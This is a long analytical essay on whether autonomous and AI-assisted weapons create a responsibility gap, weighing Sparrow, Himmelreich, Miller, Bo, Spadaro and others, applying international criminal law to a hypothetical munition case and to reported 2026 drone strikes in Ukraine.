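Sparrow was concerned with future weapons that learn from experience and act on something like goals of their own. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised no new problem because they resembled other long-range weapons that can go astray. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, distinguishes Sparrow's argument from worries about proliferation or abuse by states, which better policy might fix. Sparrow's objection would apply even to a weapon used by a well-behaved army.

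### Must someone answer for every death?

Sparrow defends the moral premise mainly by appealing to respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemies, he writes, we treat them "like vermin". He also holds that relatives are entitled to know who killed someone and why. His practical reason is that courts cannot enforce the laws of war if they cannot identify anyone to prosecute.

But some deaths in war are accidents. In Matthias's civilian example, a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society shares the loss through taxes or insurance. Sparrow accepts that such accidents also happen in war, and objects only to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible.

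Given that concession, a new weapon that left nobody to blame for one wrongful death in a thousand would pass Sparrow's test. He needs to show that deaths with nobody to blame would be common, which depends on how engineers build the weapon and how armies use it.

The premise also implies, strangely, that a weapon that kills more civilians can be preferable because someone can be blamed for the deaths. Suppose one weapon will kill ten civilians in a campaign, with an officer to blame for each death, and another will kill three, with nobody to blame. Few people living under the bombs would choose the first. Sparrow could rightly reply that numbers are not all that matters in war, but having someone to blame is a weak reason to accept seven more deaths.

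Even if a death was an accident and nobody acted badly, whoever took the risk still owes the victim's family an explanation and some form of repair. Insurance and taxes spread the losses from a risky technology among people who mostly benefit from it, but a family in a bombed town gets no benefit from the enemy's weapons.

### Programmers and machines

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing programmers. The first is that if a manufacturer has disclosed that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, the people who use it anyway take on the responsibility. This is usually right, but it means that someone is still responsible. The second is that a weapon which learns may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming the programmers for those choices, he says, would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

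The comparison with parents is weak because a developer chooses whether a weapon keeps learning after release, whereas children grow up whatever their parents decide. Matthias describes programmers losing control step by step as they adopt new methods, but someone decides to adopt each method. His claim that society has no choice is more plausible for medical diagnosis than for weapons, which armed forces can decline to buy or can restrict to certain uses.

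The premise about the machine is harder to dispute. Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering that we would regret inflicting if the robot turned out to be innocent. A robot that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, and sending it to be destroyed would be as bad as sending a soldier to die, which defeats the purpose of building it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the objection that there would be no appropriate subject of punishment. Even if punishing a robot made sense, relatives who want to know why an army took the risk would still have to ask a human being. The argument therefore depends mostly on its premise about the commander.

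### What a commander controls

Sparrow accepts that a commander who fires artillery is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. He says the same would hold for autonomous weapons if autonomy meant only unpredictability. But he argues that a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that adults do not fully control them but not mature enough to be responsible.

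The comparison with child soldiers counts against the argument that no one can be held responsible, because creating a danger one can't control is often a good reason for blame. If a militia leader gives rifles to ten-year-olds and they shoot villagers, most people would blame the leader, and would blame him more because the children can't bear the blame themselves. People would also blame a soldier who lays mines in a field where children play, even though he can't control which child steps on one.

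Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, makes a similar point more precisely. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations where the commander gives a certain order, and in none where the commander doesn't. A commander who orders a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs a particular truck, because in slightly different circumstances it might bomb another truck or nothing. But the commander does control whether the weapon is on patrol, with some risk of bombing something.

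Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two people at random. The killer does not control which one dies, but is plainly responsible. Because the killer wants someone dead, Himmelreich adds a case in which the person responsible has no such wish. A commander sends rangers to rescue a climber who will die without help. Everyone knows the rescue is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander must explain the decision and perhaps apologize, so in Himmelreich's terms she is *answerable*, but she is not necessarily *blameworthy*.

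The outcome the commander controls is rather unspecific. "Some target is bombed or no target is bombed" is true of every patrol, so controlling it amounts to controlling whether the weapon takes off. The size of the risk makes that control morally serious. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a harm can be and still count as part of what the commander controls.

If a weapon has a 1% chance of making a wrongful strike on each mission, a commander who launches it once can reasonably hope that nothing will go wrong. One who launches it 300 times should expect about three wrongful strikes and has a 95% chance of at least one. Matthias dismisses statistics of this sort, arguing that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors. He is right about a single lift, but someone who launches a weapon hundreds of times can use the same kind of figure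 to forecast deaths.

Whether this closes the gap depends on whether Sparrow requires someone to be blameworthy or only answerable. If someone must be blameworthy, a gap may remain when a careful commander's weapon fails. But relatives who want to know who made the decision and why can learn that from a commander who is only answerable. Much of Sparrow's case for the moral premise therefore supports requiring someone to be answerable, and commanders usually are. The exception is a commander who had no real choice about using the weapon, in which case the question is whether the person who gave the order is answerable.

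### Accepting responsibility in advance

*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) agrees with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. It proposes that a person of high military or political standing sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever autonomous weapons do. The signatory would do this in exchange for the prestige of the office, and would be responsible even for strikes to which they had no other causal link.

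A promise can create some kinds of responsibility but not others. If I agree to pay for the windows my neighbour's son breaks, I owe the money, but he is still the one who broke them. A general can promise to explain every wrongful strike, apologize to the survivors and resign if there are too many such strikes. But if the general did nothing wrong, blaming them would be inaccurate even with their consent, and punishing them would be the unfairness to officers that Sparrow feared.

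A general who signs without asking for the test results can also deserve blame for signing, since that is ordinary carelessness, committed before any weapon is used. The proposal may do the most good by making someone senior read those results, because that person's career would depend on them.

### Joint responsibility

Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, considers the candidates for responsibility together rather than one at a time, and denies that there is a moral gap. If politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and used it anyway, they are responsible for the bad results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

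In a later journal article, Miller (2025) explains collective responsibility as joint responsibility, in which each person is responsible for their own contribution and, together with the others, for the outcome. The group is not guilty in place of its members. He describes an analyst who studies drone video and concludes that a man is burying a bomb, and an operator who relies on that conclusion and fires. Neither would act without the other, and they share the aim of killing the man if and only if he is burying a bomb. They therefore kill him together, and neither can avoid responsibility by pointing to the other's role.

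This fits a drone crew well, but it is a much poorer fit for a contractor who drew boxes around lorries in images two years earlier. The contractor did not share the crew's aim and may not have known that the images were for targeting. Any responsibility the contractor has comes from what they knew or should have asked about the use of their work, not from taking part in a joint killing. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013), draws on the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility between ranks. But many of the people who shape a targeting system work for companies outside that chain.

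### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, when he wrote about government officials. He thought that when a policy goes wrong, blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organization could not replace asking what each official did and knew.

In a responsibility gap, no person meets the conditions for blame. In a problem of many hands, several people may meet them, but their shares are small, hidden or disputed. An investigator with complete records and unlimited time could tell the two apart, because with many hands she would find people who did something wrong, while in a true gap she would understand exactly what happened and still have nobody to blame. The two are easy to confuse because complexity makes both worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* discusses Matthias's gap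 alongside the general difficulty of tracing who is responsible for what a complex system does.

People who each bear a small share of the blame can together cause great harm. If five people independently check each target file, and a careful check catches a certain error 80% of the time, all five will miss it in about one of every 3,000 files that contain it. But if each person is less careful because four others are also checking, and catches the error only 40% of the time, all five will miss it in about one of every 13.

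Each lapse triples the chance of a miss, so five together multiply it by 243, even though none of the five people did anything dramatic. Each could truthfully say that if the other four had been careful, their own lapse would have raised the risk only to about one in 1,000. But all of them could have known that their colleagues were tempted to relax for the same reason, so "someone else was checking" is a poor excuse.

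Decision-support systems mostly raise this problem, because people still check and approve the targets. According to the officers' account of the Lavender case, people set the threshold, shortened the check and knew roughly how often the system was wrong. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, points out that armed forces mainly pursue teams of humans and machines. It warns that comparing humans with autonomous weapons as if they were rivals can make an accountability gap look inevitable. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) treats every person, decision and technology leading up to a use of force as a point where accountability can succeed or fail.

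Work from 2026 often describes Thompson's problem as a gap. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* (Chateigner, 2026) describes an "accountability gap" in which responsibility diffuses across designers, operators and policymakers. If responsibility is spread among them, they each hold some of it, so it is not true that no one is responsible. *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, 2026) adds that allies who develop systems together, as Australia does with Britain and the United States under the AUKUS pact, must also divide responsibility between countries.

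Autonomous weapons fit the idea of a gap better, since no one makes a decision between activation and strike. But people still choose the target profile, the area and the time limit, and others decide that the weapon is good enough to use. The idea of a gap also fits some decision support systems better. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who has seconds to act on a computer's label of friend or foe. If the label is wrong and the pilot cannot check it, blaming the pilot is hardly fairer than blaming someone who launched an autonomous weapon. In both cases, responsibility depends largely on what the people who introduced the system could have foreseen.

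### One strike, three kinds of error

In a hypothetical case, a commander faces an enemy that fires rockets from farmland. She launches a loitering munition to search one valley for two hours and attack any rocket launcher it detects. Nobody can call it back. It mistakes a lorry carrying irrigation pipes for a launcher and kills the driver and his two sons.

The table gives three versions of this invented case. All three have the same orders and the same deaths, and differ only in what people could have foreseen.

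| The error | Chance of attacking a pipe lorry at each encounter | What testers had found | Test passes needed for a 95% chance of seeing the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and accepted | 1 in 50 | The 1-in-50 rate, which they reported to the commander | About 150 |
| Testing would have revealed it | 1 in 50 | No wrongful attacks in 5,000 passes, but the tests included no pipe lorries | About 150 |
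| No reasonable test would have found it | 1 in a million | No wrongful attacks in 5,000 passes, with pipe lorries included | About 3 million |

**If the error rate was known**, the commander must answer first. With ten pipe lorries on the valley's roads during the two hours, the munition had about an 18% chance of attacking one. If she launches 30 such munitions in a month, she should expect five or six such attacks. Whether she deserves blame depends on what the rockets were doing and what else she could have tried. If the lorries stay off the road at night and the munition works in the dark, launching it by day was reckless. The officials who approved a weapon with this error rate for use in farmland share the responsibility. The developer bears little of it because it told its customer the truth, unless it knew of an easy fix and kept quiet.

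**If testing would have revealed the error**, most of the blame shifts from the commander to the people who planned the tests and accepted the results. At 100 passes a day, two days of testing with a pipe lorry would probably have exposed the problem. Whoever planned tests for a weapon meant for farmland and left out farm vehicles was negligent, as was the procurement official who accepted 5,000 clean passes without asking what the munition had flown over. The commander shares the blame if the report listed the vehicles and she had time to read it. If she saw only the headline figure, she still has to explain why she launched the weapon, but she had a reasonable excuse for trusting it. An investigator might struggle to divide the blame between the tester and the official, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands, but both are still to blame.

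If no reasonable test would have found the error, there may be nobody to blame. The munition might fail only when wet pipes, low sun and one unusual pattern of radio interference coincide. At 100 passes a day, three million passes would take 82 years. A simulator could run that many much faster, but it would find the error only if its designers had thought to include the interference. This version of the case comes closest to the gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe. It also closely resembles an accident with an ordinary weapon, such as a shell that falls short because of a flaw in the metal that no inspector could have seen.

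The commander still owes the family an explanation of why she sent the munition into a valley where there was traffic. Once investigators have found the cause, the error is foreseeable. If the armed forces keep using the same munition without fixing it or restricting its use, whoever allows that is responsible for any further deaths the error causes.

Testing can put an upper limit on a weapon's error rate, even when some of the possible errors are unforeseen. After 5,000 representative passes without a wrongful attack, testers can be 95% confident that the rate of wrongful attacks from all causes is below about 3 in 5,000. A commander can weigh that risk without knowing what might cause it. But the limit holds only if the tests resemble the battlefield and the weapon has not changed since. Miller suggests that a self-learning weapon may be predictable enough if engineers prevent it from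 learning during a mission.

If a weapon keeps learning in the field, its earlier test results can become worthless. The commander who launches it then doesn't know how large the risk is, and she can know that she doesn't. Even though she cannot foresee the particular error, she is fairly easy to blame if she knowingly sends such a weapon into a populated area, because she is putting other people's lives at a risk she cannot estimate. This counts against the view that learning machines are the clearest source of responsibility gaps.

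### Institutional choice and legal compliance

Filler argues more generally that any accountability gap created by AI comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology itself. He thinks that if nobody can reliably predict how a system will behave in a setting, using it there is unethical and the chain of command that authorizes its use is culpable. He also warns of a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and layers of approval let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorized and not really theirs.

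The claim is convincing when people knew about an error and accepted the risk, or chose not to test for it. It goes slightly too far when no reasonable test would have found the error. An institution can choose how much unknown risk to take, but it does not choose every result, and even a careful institution will occasionally kill someone without anyone having done wrong.

Filler also thinks a commander can be at fault for refusing to use AI when it would reasonably be expected to spare civilians. That conflicts with Sparrow's original argument that such weapons are wrong to use however few people they kill. Sparrow later argued in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics had acknowledged. He still objects to it, but now chiefly because he thinks it fails to respect the humanity of the people it kills.

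Governments tend to discuss the gap as a question of law. The British government, quoted in *What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, holds that there is no gap in how international humanitarian law applies to autonomy in weapons. This may well be correct, but Sparrow's question is a different one. The law can apply to every strike even when no individual is to blame for a resulting death. Whether a court could convict anyone depends on further tests of intent and knowledge.

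Elke Schwarz criticizes this legal focus in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026). She thinks efforts to build "responsible AI" concentrate on whether a system meets legal requirements, although what is lawful is not always ethical. The Latin roots of "responsibility" suggest pledging something in return, and Schwarz uses the word to describe a relationship in which one person answers to another. People affected by force must count as human beings in that relationship, not as data points.

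Schwarz's view explains why the driver's family has a claim in all three versions of the case. A certificate that the munition passed its tests does not satisfy that claim, even if every test was thorough. But the compliance work she finds too narrow is also how anyone would discover that a munition attacks one pipe lorry in 50, and her account does not settle whether the commander, the tester or the procurement official should face the family. Her account is more useful for assessing the combined harm of many strikes, which no investigation of a single strike will cover. An army could make thousands of lawful strikes, each with an acceptable error rate, and kill a great many civilians without anyone being negligent. Whoever chose to fight at that scale should have to answer for the total civilian deaths.

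## Commanders under criminal law

The commander who sent a munition into the valley owes the driver's family an explanation in every version of the story, but convicting her of a crime would be much harder. A wrongful death is a war crime only if someone committed a prohibited act with the required mental element, and people who rely on faulty software usually believe they are attacking a launcher or a soldier.

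Prosecutors can charge a commander directly with ordering or launching an unlawful attack, or they can use command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. As of 2025, nobody had tried either approach in a case about AI targeting, as Marta Bo, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute, writes in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*.

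### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies the Rome Statute. Article 30, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, sets the usual mental element as "intent and knowledge". People intend an act if they mean to do it, and they intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Few commanders want to kill civilians, so a prosecutor would usually have to prove that the commander knew civilians would die. As Spadaro (2023) notes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, the court's appeal judges have read "will occur" to mean virtual certainty, so it is not enough that the commander thought civilians might die.

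Additional Protocol I sets a different test for its most serious violations, which states must prosecute in their own courts. These include "wilfully" making civilians the object of an attack that kills or seriously injures them. In the ICRC's 1987 commentary, "wilfully" covers recklessness as well as intent. A person is reckless if they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk.

The valley commander's criminal liability depends heavily on which treaty applies. In the first version of the case, she knew that her munition had about an 18% chance of attacking a pipe lorry during the mission. Suppose she could have waited for nightfall, when the roads were empty, but didn't bother. A national court that counts recklessness as wilful could perhaps convict her, but the ICC almost certainly could not, because 18% is far below virtual certainty.

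Lawyers still disagree about how firmly the Rome Statute excludes risk-taking as a basis for criminal liability. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) says the International Criminal Court reaffirmed the exclusion in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, agrees that recklessness is excluded but reports disagreement over *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law idea close to recklessness in which a person foresees possible harm and accepts it. Excluding *dolus eventualis* as well fits the text better. Article 30 allows the definition of a particular crime to set a different standard, but the crime of attacking civilians is defined as "intentionally directing" attacks at them, which hardly lowers the standard.

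Whether an officer is virtually certain of a wrongful strike depends on whether launches are considered together or separately. An officer who launches an error-prone weapon hundreds of times can be almost sure that at least one strike will be wrongful, even if the risk on each launch is small. But the crime consists of directing an attack, and a defence lawyer would insist on judging each launch separately. A prosecutor may therefore have little use for the moral argument that commanders control the overall risk.

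The most likely violation by a weapon that confuses buses with tanks is an indiscriminate attack, which strikes military objectives and civilians without distinction. Both treaties criminalize attacks aimed at civilians and attacks known to cause excessive harm, but Bo points out that neither has a separate crime for failing to distinguish. International judges have instead treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, most recently in the ICC's case against Bosco Ntaganda. Bo finds this awkward because the crime of attacking civilians involves aiming at them, while an indiscriminate attack is hardly aimed at all. Failing to take the precautions in Article 57, such as verifying a target, isn't a crime under either treaty.

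### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Command responsibility seems to offer a way around these problems, because a military commander can be guilty without intending the crime. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must show that forces under her effective control committed a crime, that she knew or should have known about it, and that she failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, repress it or refer it to the authorities. The knowledge requirement is stricter for civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

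The lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have proposed treating an autonomous weapon as the commander's subordinate, because she can direct it, confine it to an area or withdraw it, much as she can with soldiers. Spadaro objects that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon they have. An officer can move a howitzer or take it out of action, for example, but this does not make it her subordinate.

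Effective control means the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes. The ICC's trial judges listed signs of it, including the power to discipline and promote, in their 2016 judgment against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose conviction the appeal judges later overturned. A commander can reprogram or scrap a drone, but she cannot discipline it or send it for trial, so applying Article 28 to a machine would mean blaming her for failing to take steps that nobody could take.

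The second obstacle is that a subordinate must have committed a crime. A machine has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense, so it can't commit one. Buchan and Tsagourias think the prohibited act alone should be enough. They point to a soldier who kills civilians while insane. He has an excuse, but his commander may still be liable for not preventing the killing. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas machines always lack a guilty mind. If the act alone were enough, a commander could become a war criminal because of a malfunction that nobody intended or foresaw.

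The doctrine still covers crimes by the people who operate the weapon. If an operator deliberately sets a munition to attack buses, a commander who knew and did nothing is liable in the ordinary way. But her liability depends on the operator having committed a crime. If the software misled him so thoroughly that he had no guilty mind, he committed no crime, and she is not liable under the doctrine for failing to prevent one.

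Spadaro thinks this changes after the first failure. Suppose the munition unexpectedly hits a lorry carrying pipes. The operator has committed no crime, so neither has the commander. Once both of them know about the problem, the commander may have to ground the munition until engineers fix it. If she doesn't, and an operator then commits a war crime with it, she is liable.

That is sensible, but it helps less at the ICC than it seems to. On Tuesday the operator knows that the munition might hit another lorry. Unless the fault is almost certain to recur, he is at most reckless, so under the Rome Statute he still commits no crime for which the commander could be held responsible. The "should have known" test for commanders is low, but it applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, which requires a much higher level of knowledge or intent. Notice of a fault matters more in a national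 court that accepts recklessness.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe they were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

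The evidence comes from a New York Times investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes. Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators examined wreckage from the drone and from other Molniya drones that had hit the city. The drones carried video cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars.

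The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain images that helped it stay on course. They said its code showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognize. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, where it would choose its final target itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports that operators had sent it towards a specific petrol station. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, they had programmed it to destroy the propane tanks there, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

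This is fairly good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but weaker evidence of what it did in its last seconds. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones with Nvidia modules inside, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The experts work for, or alongside, a country at war with Russia. Code that can recognize propane tanks also doesn't prove that the drone had picked one out before it crashed.

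Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, writes that the operators sent the drone to a petrol station. He asks who intended the deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". His objection would be strong if they had released the drone to search for fuel tanks across a whole region, but they sent it to a particular place. An artillery officer who shells a house seldom knows who is inside, and judges can still find that he attacked the house.

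The machine's contribution was also rather narrow. Cruise missiles have steered themselves for decades by comparing the ground below with stored images. Unlike them, the drone could reportedly choose which object to hit when it arrived. A prosecutor would therefore start with people's choice of the station as a target before launch.

A petrol station is normally a civilian object, but it could be a military objective if army vehicles refuelled there. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I. The ICC can try Russians for crimes committed in Ukraine even though Russia is not a member. The outcome would depend heavily on what the commander who ordered the attack knew. The published evidence does not establish this, so the table covers four possibilities.

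| What the commander knew or believed | Rome Statute | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| The station served only civilians | Strong case for intentionally attacking a civilian object, wherever the drone came down | Possible case, if he was at least reckless about killing people there |
| Army vehicles refuelled there | A crime only if he knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive | Much the same |
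| Army vehicles refuelled there, and these drones often crashed into nearby buildings | Probably no crime, unless a crash among civilians was virtually certain | Possible case, if "wilfully" includes recklessness |
| Army vehicles refuelled there, and no drone had failed like this before | Probably no crime | Probably no crime |

If the station had no military use, the drone's autonomy would not give the commander a defence. The Rome Statute criminalises directing the attack, so he could still be guilty even though the drone missed the tanks. In the third row, however, the weapon's unreliability helps him, because he can say that he aimed at a lawful target and was never certain of any other result.

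Command responsibility would extend liability to more senior officers, but only if a subordinate had committed a crime. Suppose the officer who selected the station knew it was civilian. His superiors would then be liable if they should have known about such attacks and did not try to stop them. Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, which would have given the superiors about two months to notice a pattern.

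Spadaro counts obtaining reports on attacks among the measures that a superior may have to take. A commander who chooses a weapon that can't send data back, like a drone without an antenna, has all the more reason to look for other evidence, such as satellite images or Ukrainian news. If he looks at none, the lack of data from the weapon is a weak excuse.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Ukraine had reportedly already gone further. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 in which ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human approval. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says they killed at least two combatants.

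The only source for the story is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose company made the drones and who has an interest in advertising them. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and officially says it doesn't field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. But Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has described tests in Crimea of AI that selects targets independently.

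If Kokhanovskyy is telling the truth, these drones were more autonomous than the one in Zaporizhzhia, because nobody chose a building for them. But the known killings were probably not crimes, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and nobody has reported that either was true of the dead. Criminal liability depends more on who died, and what the commander knew about them, than on how autonomous the weapon was.

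The commander could still have been taking a serious legal risk. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. If the commander had believed that and known that villagers were still living in the search area, a prosecutor could have argued that he was virtually certain they would die. Intent may be easier to prove against someone who launches a weapon that kills everyone than against someone whose weapon makes an occasional mistake. A surrendering soldier would have been in the same danger as a villager, and Bo notes that many states accept that training a system to recognize surrender is hard.

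Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave few operator logs or video recordings, which makes violations easier to deny. Zaporizhzhia is a partial exception because some drones failed to explode and the computer was readable. Russia could easily prevent this by encrypting the data in the next batch. A recovered computer can show where someone sent a drone, but not what that person believed about the petrol station.

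### Heller and Bo on unpunished mistakes

Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics exaggerate how much autonomous weapons would change. In a 2023 article that Bo quotes at length, he notes that the law already leaves many wrongful deaths unpunished. A soldier who fires at a car, sincerely believing it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime, and neither does someone who launches a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions. In Heller's view, an accountability gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing gap for human soldiers. He expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets than people do, which would make the gap smaller.

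Whether Heller is right depends partly on how one measures a gap in accountability. Suppose human soldiers make 100 fatal mistakes and courts punish ten of them, while autonomous weapons in the same campaign make 50 and courts punish none. The number of unpunished mistakes falls from 90 to 50, but the share that goes unpunished rises from 90% to 100%. Heller could fairly call this an improvement, since 50 fewer fatal mistakes matter more to the people living in the war zone than ten convictions. The critics could reply that an army that never faces punishment has less reason to keep its mistakes down to 50.

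Bo's reply to Heller rejects comparing machines' error rates with those of human soldiers, because there are no good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate, since a labeller's mistake can look like an operator's. And obeying the law requires judgements about context as well as accurate object recognition.

The missing statistics are a serious problem for Heller, whose case depends on autonomous weapons making fewer mistakes. The difficulty of separating human errors from machine errors is less serious, because a military could in principle compare wrongful deaths per strike with and without a particular system. It would not need to decide whose error caused each death. Few militaries publish such figures, for reasons of secrecy.

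Bo also argues that the existing gap is not inevitable. She attributes the scarcity of prosecutions to laws aimed mainly at intended harm, a lack of political will, and the belief that some mistakes are bound to happen. She also cites the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe strikes after which everyone involved can believe someone else was at fault. The officer who estimated the casualties felt pressured by the commander, and the commander trusted the estimate.

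Bo has the stronger argument here. The fact that human soldiers already escape punishment is a reason not to single out autonomous weapons, but it doesn't justify accepting either gap. Heller is right, though, that some mistakes shouldn't be crimes. A soldier who takes every reasonable step and still mistakes a car for a tank has had terrible luck, and prison wouldn't make other soldiers more careful.

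### What followed Kunduz and Kabul

The two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan show what happens after such mistakes when no autonomous weapon is involved. The military acted faster on them than on Minab. On 3 October 2015, the crew of a US gunship was looking for a building that Taliban fighters had seized, but fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz instead. The charity had already given US forces the hospital's coordinates.

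The military disciplined sixteen people, including a general. Their sanctions ranged from counselling and letters of reprimand to removal from command, and nobody faced criminal charges. Although the military found no war crime, its investigators concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and their rules of engagement.

A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The drone's operators had followed an aid worker's car for hours because they believed he was planning a bombing. The Air Force's inspector general found mistakes but no violation of the law, and that December Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted senior commanders' advice to punish no one.

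Together the strikes killed at least 52 people and led to sixteen administrative sanctions and no trials, so Heller's factual premise is sound. Crootof blames confirmation bias in both cases, meaning that the operators read ambiguous signs as proof of what they already believed. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Such accidents were common long before they could be attributed to a drone's software.

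But the outcomes also support Bo, because they depended partly on prosecutors' choices. US military law includes dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, neither of which requires an intention to kill, so prosecutors could have brought charges over Kunduz even without a war crime. They might have lost, because the crew were under pressure and had poor information. Prosecutors could bring the same charges against an American commander who carelessly launched an autonomous weapon.

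### Liability for recklessness

The most direct fix would be to amend the Rome Statute or national law so that recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The crime would then cover a commander who knows that a drone often crashes among houses and launches it over a town for no pressing reason. It might also cover commanders who bypassed warnings about old intelligence, as CNN's sources say happened before the Minab strike. The ICC would have no jurisdiction over that strike, however, because neither Iran nor the United States is a member.

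Crootof disagrees. She considers the high bar for war crimes appropriate and thinks nobody should be criminally liable for wartime acts that were not wilful. Her worry deserves weight, because every attack near civilians involves some risk and commanders often have to act on poor information. A vague standard could turn an honest misjudgement into a war crime in hindsight. The word "unjustified" partly addresses this. An officer who accepts a 5% risk of error to stop rockets landing on a city has a justification, but one who accepts it just to avoid waiting until dark does not.

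A recklessness standard would also cover fewer people than its supporters might hope. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, summarizing Bo's earlier research, says that even lower standards such as *dolus eventualis* would not be met in most situations where people and machines work together. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and an operator who trusts the label on the screen may never think of it. Negligence would cover the person who should have realized, but Spadaro regards criminal negligence as unfair to commanders who have only nominal control. She is probably right about war crimes, which carry some of the heaviest penalties in law. A military offence with a lighter sentence would suit carelessness better.

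### Liability for failing to stop a system

A second proposal focuses on the person who watches the weapon. Bo gives the example of a system programmed to attack tanks that heads for a bus full of civilians. The operator sees the danger and could suspend the attack but does nothing. Bo expects such failures to intervene to become a main cause of civilian harm as people move from firing weapons to supervising them.

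Many national legal systems treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The Rome Statute is less clear, because its drafters removed a general provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what that implies. Even where the law allows a conviction for an omission, the operator would be guilty only if they had the required mental element.

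They would also need to have had the time and means to stop the attack. Otherwise an operator responsible for 20 munitions, with three seconds for each, would become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame in place of whoever assigned the work.

Nobody could have stopped the Zaporizhzhia drone once it was in the air, so no one would have been liable for failing to intervene. If the law punished only that failure, a commander could avoid prosecution by removing a drone's antenna so that no one could stop it. In their *Introduction* to a journal issue on war crimes and autonomous weapons, Gaeta and Bo conclude that the doctrine can apply widely only if people keep the ability to supervise and halt attacks. Where commanders have given up that ability, prosecutors should examine the decision to launch without it.

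### A duty to know the weapon's limits

Spadaro thinks commanders already have a duty to understand their weapons well enough to judge whether they can use them lawfully. No treaty states this duty explicitly, but she derives it from the duty in Article 57 to take constant care to spare civilians, which commanders can hardly fulfil with weapons they don't understand. Operators would need to learn how the system works, how it tends to fail and how to switch it off. Commanders would need to know enough to limit its area and hours of use.

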